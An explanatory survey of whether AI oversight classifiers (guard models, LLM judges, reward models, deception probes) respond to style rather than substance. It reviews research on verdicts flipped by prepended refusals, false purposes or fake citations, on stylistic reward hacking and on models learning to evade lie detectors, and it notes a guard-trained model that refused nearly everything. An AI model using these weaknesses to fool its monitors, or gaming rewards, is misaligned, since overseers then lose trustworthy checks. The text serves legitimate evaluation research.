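# Do AI oversight classifiers judge style or substance?

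## What oversight classifiers are and how they come to rely on style

An oversight classifier is an automatic system that scores or labels an AI model's output so that people can supervise the model. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents handle far more text than their staff could read, so software checks it first, and often nobody checks it afterward. Some classifiers block replies before they reach the user. Others produce the safety figures in published evaluations, provide scores used to train models, or select transcripts for a person to check. People who act on a classifier's results usually have not read the text it evaluated.

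That arrangement works only if the verdict depends on the *substance* of a reply, which is the property the classifier exists to judge, such as usable harmful content, correctness or deception. The *style* of a reply is its tone, length, formatting, confidence and register. A wrong answer in tidy bullet points is still wrong. But classifiers learn from examples in which style and substance tend to be correlated.

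### Four kinds of classifier

A *guard model* is trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, usually to filter out the unsafe ones. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples with public weights. According to the comparison in *NExT-Guard* (2026), WildGuard judges separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, while ShieldGemma works by risk category.

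The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team built one guard. The guard takes moderation instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation as input. It generates a few words giving a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe), the category of harm and, for replies, whether the assistant refused. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Several general-purpose Qwen models voted on missing labels. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful replies, so the team used base models, which have had no training as assistants, to write unsafe ones.

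Some guards receive the safety policy itself, as Qwen3Guard does in its instructions, and others do not. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier is not given the policy, only thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, and has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the content and produces a verdict with its reasoning. It is slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it.

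An *LLM judge* is a general language model given written grading instructions, called a rubric, and asked for a verdict. It may grade one reply at a time, compare two, or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, sort the uses into measuring performance, improving models (by supplying feedback or rewards) and producing labelled data. Most of the headline numbers in AI safety come from judges, which decide whether an attack on a model counts as a success. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, point out that defence evaluations and safety leaderboards also depend on these verdicts.

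One kind of classifier is often used to evaluate another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's filters against people trying to extract weapons information. Language models wrote a rubric for each target question and graded the replies. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The filters' published robustness therefore depends partly on the models that did the grading.

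A *reward model* turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, r. Its training data are comparisons, in which a person or another AI model has looked at two replies to the same prompt and chosen one. The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises to about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, to about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

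Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so features that both replies share cancel out, and any feature found only in the chosen reply could be rewarded. The data don't show which difference led the annotator to choose it. Suppose a reward model could register only whether a reply has bullet points, and annotators picked the bulleted reply 70% of the time when just one of the two had them. The best fit gives bullet points a reward of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, even if every annotator chose purely on accuracy and the more accurate writers happened to like bullets. A model that also registers accuracy will give bullets a smaller reward, but still some, as long as it detects accuracy imperfectly and bullets still carry information about it. Developers then train a language model to produce replies with high r, which gives it an incentive to produce features that were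 rewarded by accident.

Guard models can also supply the reward for training. The Qwen Team used its guard's verdict this way, and when that verdict was the only reward, the trained model refused nearly everything in the test set.

A *deception detector* is a classifier for whether a model is lying or misleading. Some work from the transcript, much as an LLM judge does. Others use an *activation probe*, a small classifier, usually linear, whose input is the monitored model's internal activations: the long list of numbers that the network computes at each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe is

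p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Developers need labelled lies to fit w, and they often get them by instructing a model to lie. The resulting score mostly serves to flag transcripts for review.

Cunningham and colleagues built probes of this form to detect harmful content instead of deception. The method appeals to companies because the model already produces the activations when it runs, so a probe adds very little computation. In their system, a probe screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. A probe can still react to a single word even though it reads the model's internal activations, so they averaged its raw output over a sliding window of tokens to keep one token with an extremely high activation from flagging a whole reply.

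### How a shortcut forms

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Take 1,000 replies, half of them safe and half unsafe. Many of the safe ones are refusals, so 90% of the safe replies contain an apology, against 5% of the unsafe ones. A classifier that reads only the apology, and answers "safe" when it finds one, does this:

| | Apology: answers "safe" | No apology: answers "unsafe" |
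|---|---|---|
| 500 safe replies | 450 correct | 50 wrongly flagged |
| 500 unsafe replies | 25 missed | 475 correct |

The classifier gets 925 of 1,000 replies right, or 92.5%, so it looks like a decent detector of harm. But it misses every harmful reply that apologises, and few people would notice because there are only 25 of them here. If the model under supervision began to apologise in all its harmful replies, the same classifier would catch none of them, and its accuracy on a balanced set would fall to 45%, which is worse than random guessing.

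Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It reduces errors on the training examples, and relying on the apology removes most of those errors at once. After that, only the 75 replies that the shortcut gets wrong push the classifier strongly toward learning something else.

Developers know about this problem and sometimes try to prevent it. The Qwen Team generated safe prompts with wording similar to the unsafe ones, pairing a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that a classifier could not infer the label from the verb. These pairs cover only prompts, however. Taking unsafe replies from base models could introduce another shortcut, because base models and polished assistants write differently and a classifier might learn that difference in style. The report does not show that this happened, but a test set built the same way would not reveal it.

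The shortcuts a classifier learns depend on what its training data covers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a 2021 test of four hate-speech classifiers. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between roughly 18% and 40% on harmless uses of slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to friendly profanity being common in benign training text and friendly slurs being rare, so that for slurs the word alone determined the score.

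A written policy removes one way a classifier can learn a shortcut, because the classifier no longer has to guess the rule from examples alone. But its training can still depend on labels. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, and if those judgments relied on style, the reward would have encouraged the model to rely on it too.

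### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless or honest item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful or deceptive one that it lets through. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The apology rule has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 5%.

The apology rule's 10% false positive rate is far too high for a deployed filter, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. If one exchange in a thousand were harmful, the rule would flag about 99,900 harmless exchanges in every million, along with 950 harmful ones. The system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while the previous generation had refused 0.38%.

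How many false positives to accept is partly a policy choice. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests flagged by its classifiers went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company had tuned the classifiers to be strict, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions, but they diverted most requests in biology and chemistry. Two months later, the company announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut the biology diversions by about 85%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier lets through. Those false positives came from defining the forbidden topic broadly, so they are not evidence that the classifier relied on style.

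Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. *AUROC* measures the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item, such as a harmful reply, scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The apology rule has an AUROC of 0.925, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out a shortcut either if the test set contains the same coincidence as the training set. A classifier with a good AUROC can also have a badly placed threshold. A low false positive rate can mean that the classifier flags very little, and Sabadin and colleagues found that counting only false positives can make a system seem fairest to the language it handles worst.

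The source of the training text also matters. *On-policy* data are replies that the monitored model wrote itself, and *off-policy* data come from elsewhere, such as other models, human writers or scripts. Off-policy examples are easier to collect, especially of behaviour that the monitored model rarely shows, but the classifier may learn patterns specific to their source that the monitored model doesn't share. One response is to train a separate classifier for each model on its own labelled outputs, which the benchmark in *Kelp* (2025) supports.

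### History

The problem is older than chatbots. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied two large datasets for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written each second sentence to fit a given label. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentences alone. The task can't be done properly without the first sentence, yet the classifier labelled 67% of one dataset (SNLI) and about 53% of the other (MultiNLI) correctly, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. It could do this because the workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, and apparently wrote many of the sentences that follow from the first by deleting words, so negation and length were clues to the label. The researchers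 called such clues annotation artifacts. They then split the test data into an easy part, which the word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Removing the easy examples would not necessarily have helped, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

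A year later, the same mechanism appeared in content moderation. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what they called White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), so accuracy alone would have hidden the bias. Much of the bias came from the labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

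### The question today

Those classifiers were small and built for one task. Current guards and judges start from large language models that are much better at understanding text, but it's unclear whether they repeat the pattern. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, on hateful messages and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than a native-speaking annotator. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Either poor command of a language or reliance on surface wording could explain the shortfall. Tests that keep the content fixed and change only the surrounding text give stronger evidence. In one such test, by Zhou and colleagues, most safety judges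 barely changed their verdicts, but one reversed about a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when a brief refusal was placed before the harmful text.

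## Three views of how serious the problem is

Researchers who study these classifiers agree that some of them respond to style, but disagree about how much that undermines them. Most published positions are close to one of three views. On the *surface view*, the classifiers largely respond to the surface of a text, and their good test scores hide this. On the *local-fault view*, the errors are specific to particular classifiers and usually small when a test holds the content fixed, and developers can find and fix them. On the *training-pressure view*, the average size of the errors is the wrong measure, because a model trained against a classifier learns to exploit whatever bias is left in it. Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification, and several papers contain evidence for more than one.

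### The surface view

The case starts from how researchers check a judge. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the terms "reliability" and "validity" from measurement theory in social science. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the concept it is meant to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. A judge that called every apologetic reply safe could be perfectly reliable without being valid, and taking the majority verdict from ten runs would not correct the error.

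Judges are trusted mostly because their scores correlate with human scores, which is called convergent validity. Chehbouni and colleagues think this proves little, partly because the human scores are an unreliable standard. They looked at how three papers had tested judges against SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators had rated fluency from 1 to 5, five summaries at a time, using a written definition. One of the later papers gave its judge no definition of fluency, another made up its own, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. The correlation can even be artificially high when annotators disagree a lot.

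A correlation also doesn't show which part of the human judgment the judge has matched. A valid measure should not change with things it isn't meant to measure, a property called discriminant validity. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, and in which safety judges changed their verdicts after researchers added an apology. They infer that safety judges rely on loose proxies, such as whether the reply is a refusal. A judge's explanations don't settle the matter, because the studies they reviewed tested only whether the explanations were coherent or stable, not whether they reflected how the judge had reached its verdict.

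Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) raise the same worry about test sets in *Safer or Luckier?*. If most of the safe replies in a human-labelled set apologise, high agreement with the labels doesn't show whether a judge understands safety or has only learned to favour apologies. They tested 11 judges and found that those agreeing more closely with people were not reliably more resistant to restyling. They conclude that researchers have to measure agreement and resistance separately.

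*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument, which would apply even if the human labels were perfect. A judge comparing two replies must weigh accuracy against completeness, tone and other criteria, and its instructions rarely specify how. Some of the weighting therefore comes from the judge itself, which Feuer and colleagues call implicit bias. In their tests, judges gave most of the weight to style. They suggest this happens because popular benchmarks ask a few hundred questions on a wide range of topics. The right content differs from one question to the next, but a thorough and tidy manner looks much the same in every answer, so the criteria a judge can apply consistently tend to be stylistic. Developers who tune a model to score well with such a judge can end up with long, didactic, blandly polite answers to everything, which Feuer and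 colleagues call stylistic reward hacking.

Judges also receive text unlike the text researchers validated them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes safety judges that agreed closely with people on fixed test sets, but whose performance fell towards chance on replies from other models and under various attacks. The paper's human labels cover only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so those replies were harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

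The validity argument shows only that good scores don't prove a classifier understands harm. The classifier may still understand it. Chehbouni and colleagues claim only that adoption has outpaced the evidence. Establishing the full surface view would require showing that verdicts change when only the style is changed.

### The local-fault view

Zhou and colleagues ran that kind of test and explicitly declined to conclude that safety judges in general grade style over substance. The brief refusal often misled one of their judges but barely affected several others reading the same replies, so the replies can't be the cause. The researchers then took the worst-performing model and changed only its grading prompt. A shorter rubric that asked only about usable harmful content removed most of the effect. Evidently the model could recognise that content all along, and the fault lay in its original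 grading prompt.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues included a list of refusal phrases, a classifier that relies only on surface wording. Adding a single sentence reversed its verdict on every refusal it had judged correctly. No language model's verdicts were reversed nearly as often.

They also separate *tone-only* changes, which add commentary, from *claim-adding* changes, which add a new statement, such as a false reason for needing the material. The large effects came from claim-adding changes, and a critic could argue that a judge may reasonably consider a new claim. Tone-only changes reversed about 2% of the worst-affected language-model judge's correct verdicts.

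Some of the best support for this view comes from researchers who argue against it. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had replies rewritten to be longer without changing their meaning, the judges' comparisons between models barely changed. They point out that earlier studies of length bias had often added information as well as words. Known biases can also fade. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias (a preference for whichever reply comes first) in five judges, although earlier work had emphasized it.

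Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the judges and publishing a *flip rate* beside each safety score. The flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that change when only the style changes. But their test used only nine additions, all written by hand, and general-purpose judges from the small and middle tiers. A judge that withstands those nine additions may fail on others. And because each judge has its own weaknesses, the errors don't cancel out across papers that use different judges.

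### The training-pressure view

A reward model doesn't spend its working life on a fixed set of replies. The model in training keeps writing new ones, in whatever direction the score rises. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, build their case on the usual training objective, which raises the expected reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. The model that does best on this objective gives reply y to prompt x with probability

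π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model and r is the reward. The reward sits inside an exponential, so a small bonus can have a large effect on what the model writes. Take two equally good replies that are equally likely at first, and give one of them 0.2 extra for its style. On the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model prefers it 55% of the time, which most people testing the reward model would call a slight bias. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that reply by e², or about 7.4, and the model now writes it 88% of the time.

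Repairing the reward doesn't necessarily help. Style features carry some information about quality and are correlated with one another, so after a developer removes the bonus for length, training can still push the model towards the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*, and they produced a case in which penalising length made a small model more confident and less accurate.

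Lamparth and colleagues argue that ordinary tests would miss this. Developers measure a bias on an *audit distribution*, the fixed set of replies on which they test the classifier. If they estimate the length bonus there and subtract it, measuring again on the same replies necessarily gives zero. But the bias matters on the *policy-induced distribution*, the replies a model produces after training against the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved.

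The argument applies only when something optimises against the classifier. It applies fully to reward models and to any guard or detector whose output feeds into training. The pressure is weaker on a judge that only grades finished models, though developers who keep whichever version scores best are also optimising against the judge, but slowly.

### What all three accept

Supporters of all three views can agree that matching human labels on a fixed test set is not enough, that style often carries information about substance, and that classifiers differ a lot. Even Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found one judge that resisted nearly everything except changes of position. None of the main papers recommends giving up on automatic oversight. Chehbouni and colleagues see value in sparing people from reading traumatic material, and Lamparth and colleagues think better tests can close the gap they describe.

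Part of the disagreement comes from considering different uses of a judge. A judge might be accurate enough to produce a published safety figure and still work poorly as a training signal. In that case, the local-fault and training-pressure views would both be right about it.

### Five points of dispute

1. Which effects of style are errors? The surface view treats almost any movement without a change in content as a fault, while Zhou and colleagues set the claim-adding cases apart. For reward models, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a narrower standard: length may matter in general, but it should make no difference to the reward once correctness is fixed. Human readers offer another check. Soumik found that two annotators preferred formatted text only slightly more often than plain text with the same content, while four of five judges preferred it heavily.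 If careful people changed their verdicts on restyled replies as much as the judges do, many supposed errors would disappear and the local-fault view would gain. If people held steady while judges moved, that would favour the surface view.

2. How large are the errors in judges and reward models? Published figures run from almost nothing to almost total, partly because the tests differ. An added apology swayed the judges of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant far more when the two replies were otherwise identical than when they came from different models. With identical content the judge should declare a tie, but it also has nothing except style to go on. The subject matters too: Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges less reliable on bad financial advice than on violence. Large effects on ordinary,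 clearly different replies across most current classifiers would support the surface view. The local-fault view predicts a few bad outliers, with the rest near their *noise floor*, the rate at which a judge changes its verdict on an identical input. A low average would not trouble the training-pressure view, but a low worst case would.

3. Are deception detectors different? They could be worse, because nobody can read intent off a transcript. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling a reply as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a probe trained on such scenes may react to villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary. But detectors could also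 be better, since activations can differ where the text does not. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report a probe that separated a true denial from a false one when two models gave the same denial, which no reader of the text could do. Their target was statements the model believes to be false, which is easier to define than intent to mislead. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test that set truth against a misleading cue, while their own probe, trained on data that broke one such link, passed all three. Success on matched text, with lies that nobody had instructed the model to tell, would favour the local-fault view. Repeated failure whenever truth and the usual cues come apart would favour the surface view.

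4. Do better judges or retraining remove the errors? The rewritten rubric suggests that they can. Against that, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every general language-model judge tested, including a strong one that reasons before answering, although a citation does add a claim. Specialised training may make things worse, since *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found judges fine-tuned for grading easier to sway than general models. There may also be a limit to what instructions can do: judges seldom changed their evaluations when Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave them a definition of safety at odds with their own. In reward models, Fein and colleagues found that some biases gave way to a simple correction and others resisted it. A repair that held up against kinds of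 restyling its designers had never tried would be good evidence for the local-fault view. One that worked only on the kinds they had tried would suggest that the classifier had swapped one shortcut for another.

5. Does removal survive optimisation? To find out, researchers have to train a model against the corrected classifier and then measure both the real quality of its replies and the style features that the repair did not target. If quality rises and those features stay put, the local-fault view gains. If they drift while quality stalls or falls, the training-pressure view does. Lamparth and colleagues concede that even a clean result covers only the features somebody thought to measure. With deception detectors there is a further danger, which the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) sums up: a model trained against a detector may become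 honest, or it may keep lying in ways that the detector misses.

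## When a response to style is an error and when it is not

Restyling a reply and counting the changed verdicts measures error only if the verdict should have stayed the same. Often it should have, but some rewording changes the reply's meaning, and some features that look like style carry information that readers want.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) made the assumption precise in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Write x for a reply and x′ for the reply that would have existed if only its style had been different. A classifier f is free of style bias if

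f(x) = f(x′) for every such pair

They call this property counterfactual invariance. It applies to each reply separately, so a judge fails if it becomes stricter about half of the restyled replies and more lenient about the other half, even if its average score stays the same. A changed verdict violates invariance even when the new verdict is better. Zhou and colleagues found a few such cases, in which an added disclaimer led a judge to catch harmful replies that it had missed.

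In practice, x′ is hard to produce. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies the definition to reward models, gives the example of turning a reply of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. Cutting half of a reply usually removes content as well as words. Language models can do the editing, but they may change more than intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen an answer in one substantive respect while trying to keep the rest constant, and warns that such edits can accidentally shift style features. An edit meant to change only the style can presumably shift the substance in the same way. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by placing fixed text before or after an unchanged reply, but their method can't test a rewritten tone or a shorter answer.

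### Why the ideal depends on how labels arise

Without x′, researchers have to look in ordinary data for statistical patterns that an invariant classifier would produce. Veitch and colleagues show that the right pattern depends on what caused what. Sometimes the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, or when people label which text they prefer. In other cases the label causes the text. Gururangan and colleagues studied datasets in which crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. A model instructed to lie for a detector's training set also receives the label before it writes.

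Suppose that in such a set of lies and truths, 70% of the hedged replies are lies, against 30% of the unhedged ones. A perfect detector flags 70% of the hedged replies and 30% of the others, so a test that required equal rates would reject it. Here, a detector should instead give hedged and unhedged lies the same average score, and likewise hedged and unhedged truths. A stricter version of this condition is that the detector's score f(X) is independent of Z given Y, where X is the text, Z the style and Y the label.

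When the text causes the label, the right pattern can be different. Suppose people write more cheerful reviews of books than of clothes, and book buyers also click "helpful" more often. Cheerfulness then predicts helpfulness without causing it. A classifier invariant to cheerfulness should give cheerful and gloomy reviews the same distribution of scores, so the score f(X) is independent of cheerfulness Z without conditioning on the label Y.

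Training a classifier towards the wrong pattern can make it worse. Veitch and colleagues trained text classifiers with a penalty that pushed them towards one pattern or the other. On MultiNLI, where many contradictions can be identified by their negation words, the penalty that matched the causal direction greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest. The mismatched penalty didn't help, and on one set of product reviews it made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than ordinary training did.

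The right pattern of scores is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model handles style correctly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as spurious in mathematical reasoning and reports a reward model whose average score is nearly flat from short answers to long ones. That is encouraging, but padding could still raise some answers' scores and lower others' without changing the average much.

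The causal analysis doesn't determine which features should count as spurious either, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge that for each use. They also prove that an invariant classifier isn't always the best one. For example, enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes the review more helpful. A classifier that is strictly invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that detail because enthusiasm affected it, even if detail predicts helpfulness everywhere.

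### Disclaimers, stated purposes and hedges

The definition requires x and x′ to differ only in style, but added text often changes more than style. A change that affects only tone, such as a disclaimer expressing disapproval of the content, is plainly style. Changes that add a claim are harder to classify. A refusal placed before harmful text adds the false claim that the model isn't helping. A sentence giving the text an educational purpose adds a claim about its context that may or may not be true.

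Zhou and colleagues still count the changed verdicts as errors, because they asked the judges whether a reply contains usable harmful content, and a false statement in front of that content doesn't remove it. Two annotators checked a sample of 145 items and found the content unchanged in all of them. Of the 100 changed verdicts in the sample, 90 were mistakes according to the human labels. In the other ten, the source dataset had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful material. The check was limited because one annotator was an author and the other saw only 40 items.

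A different policy could make the purpose of a request relevant to the verdict. For example, if a company lets its own security staff request attack code for authorised exercises, a classifier that ignored purpose would be applying the policy wrongly. Accepting a false statement of purpose would be a serious fault, but not a reliance on tone. Fixing it requires a way to verify such statements, because ignoring them would defeat the policy.

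Hedges depend on the target even more clearly. To a harm classifier, an admission of uncertainty is style, because working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous when the writer sounds unsure. To an honesty classifier it is substance, because a model that presents a guess as a fact misrepresents what it knows. Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank four answers:

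r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so no fixed bonus or penalty for hedging can produce the right ranking. A reward model that ignored hedging would not reverse the ranking, but it would score the hedged and unhedged versions of an answer the same, which would give a model no reason to admit doubt when it was wrong.

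### What length carries

Researchers often treat length as the standard example of a style feature, but longer answers usually say more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the chance that the judge would accept the reply. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the reply, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the text a reader couldn't have predicted from the question). It grows with length.

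To separate the two, they compared altered GPT-4 answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, using GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating an answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and the repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons, so length alone did not determine the judge's choices. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic answers with about the same information mass as the originals. When the researchers changed how much detail they asked for but not desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

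Human readers had similar preferences to the judge's. They chose the concise answers over GPT-4's ordinary ones 11% of the time and the detailed answers 62% of the time, compared with 16% and 66% for the judge. A widely used statistical correction, which estimates how much length affects a judge's choices and subtracts that effect, raised the judge's figure for concise answers to 35%, much further from the human one. Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band. When lengths were matched this way, people still favoured detail, but less strongly (30% for concise answers and 56% for detailed ones), and the judge's figures were within about a percentage point of theirs.

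The sum of two terms is an assumption, and GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. Information mass measures quantity, so invented details would presumably increase it as readily as true ones. It can therefore explain why readers like a long answer, but it does not show that the answer deserves to win.

Whether people want a long answer depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request for a simple explanation of a topic, where users tend to like a fuller answer, with a narrow factual question about what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Two of the models used existing methods for removing length bias. One method balanced the training pairs by length, and the other (ODIN) learned separate scores for length and quality and discarded the length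 score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Error rate where people chose the shorter answer | Error rate on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced pairs | 59% | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 58% | 39% | 45% |
| Bu and colleagues' adaptive model | 63% | 47% | 30% |

Removing the length preference raised accuracy on one group of pairs but lowered it on the other and overall. Bu and colleagues call the second group "length-sensitive", but they defined it as every pair that the shorter answer did not win. A reward model that stops favouring length is bound to do worse on pairs selected this way, whatever people's reasons for choosing. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, though its size varied. Accuracy dropped from 61% to 54% on a set of technical questions but hardly changed on a set of multi-turn conversations.

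Their adaptive model keeps a length score and lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

reward = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and the model learns the weight w from the prompt alone. Bu and colleagues then trained language models against each reward and had GPT-4o compare the results with those from the ordinary reward. The language model trained with ODIN won 26% of comparisons and lost 40% on the length-sensitive group, but won 30% and lost 22% on the other group. The adaptive version won more often than it lost on both. GPT-4o may be biased toward long answers, which would inflate the adaptive version's results, but a single correction for every prompt still seems too crude. Some corrections even leave a reward model biased against length.

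### What preference data cannot settle

It would be convenient if the human choices themselves showed which features matter. They can't always do so, because different reward functions can fit the same choices. Suppose that in every training pair one answer is correct and formatted and the other is wrong and plain. One reward function gives 2 points for correctness and nothing for formatting. The other gives 2 points for formatting and nothing for correctness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula they predict the following:

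| Pair | Reward for correctness | Reward for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted against wrong and plain (all training pairs) | First answer wins, 88% | First answer wins, 88% |
| Correct and plain against wrong and formatted (never seen) | First answer wins, 88% | Second answer wins, 88% |

Part of the problem is a lack of the right comparisons, since a few hundred pairs of the second kind would separate the two functions, while a million more of the first kind would not.

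Even unlimited comparisons between answers can't always show whether a response to style is an error. Suppose annotators choose the formatted version of equally correct answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5. Formatting may really be worth 0.5 because it makes the answer easier to use, or it may be worth nothing and have merely swayed the annotators. Both explanations predict the same choices on every possible pair, so deciding between them requires information from outside the data, such as a test of whether readers of formatted answers understand more.

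Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. Applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, which preference data don't fully determine, no matter how many comparisons they include. They also doubt that length is entirely spurious or entirely not. It contributes directly when a longer answer is more complete, and indirectly through its links with hedging and flattery.

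*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) sets out conditions under which a pattern in preference data would reveal a cause. One is that no hidden factor influences both the replies people see and the choices they make. Users' aims can violate this condition. Someone who wants depth may ask questions that draw long replies and then prefer the longer one. A reward model trained on those choices could favor long replies even for a user who wants one line.

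Mistakes of this kind matter most once training begins. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features and noisy choices both made such mistakes worse. Systems trained on the mistaken rewards moved away from the situations in the training data and earned high predicted rewards but low true ones.

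### The objection from human preference

A reward model is trained to predict human choices, so if people prefer tidy, detailed answers, it should score those answers higher. A model that gave no weight to length or formatting would predict their choices less accurately. Bu and colleagues make a similar argument when they criticise earlier methods for treating length purely as a disturbance. People may also have good reason for the preference, since headings and lists can make a long answer easier to use.

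For a product team that wants answers people enjoy, this is mostly right. But a faithful model should favour formatting only about as much as people do, and Soumik's judges favoured it far more than the two annotators did. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the question was simply whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred a very long answer while people preferred the short one. It also matters whose preferences the model is supposed to match. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which a principle favouring neutrality over information agreed with 58% of the relevant human labels in one dataset and 41% in another.

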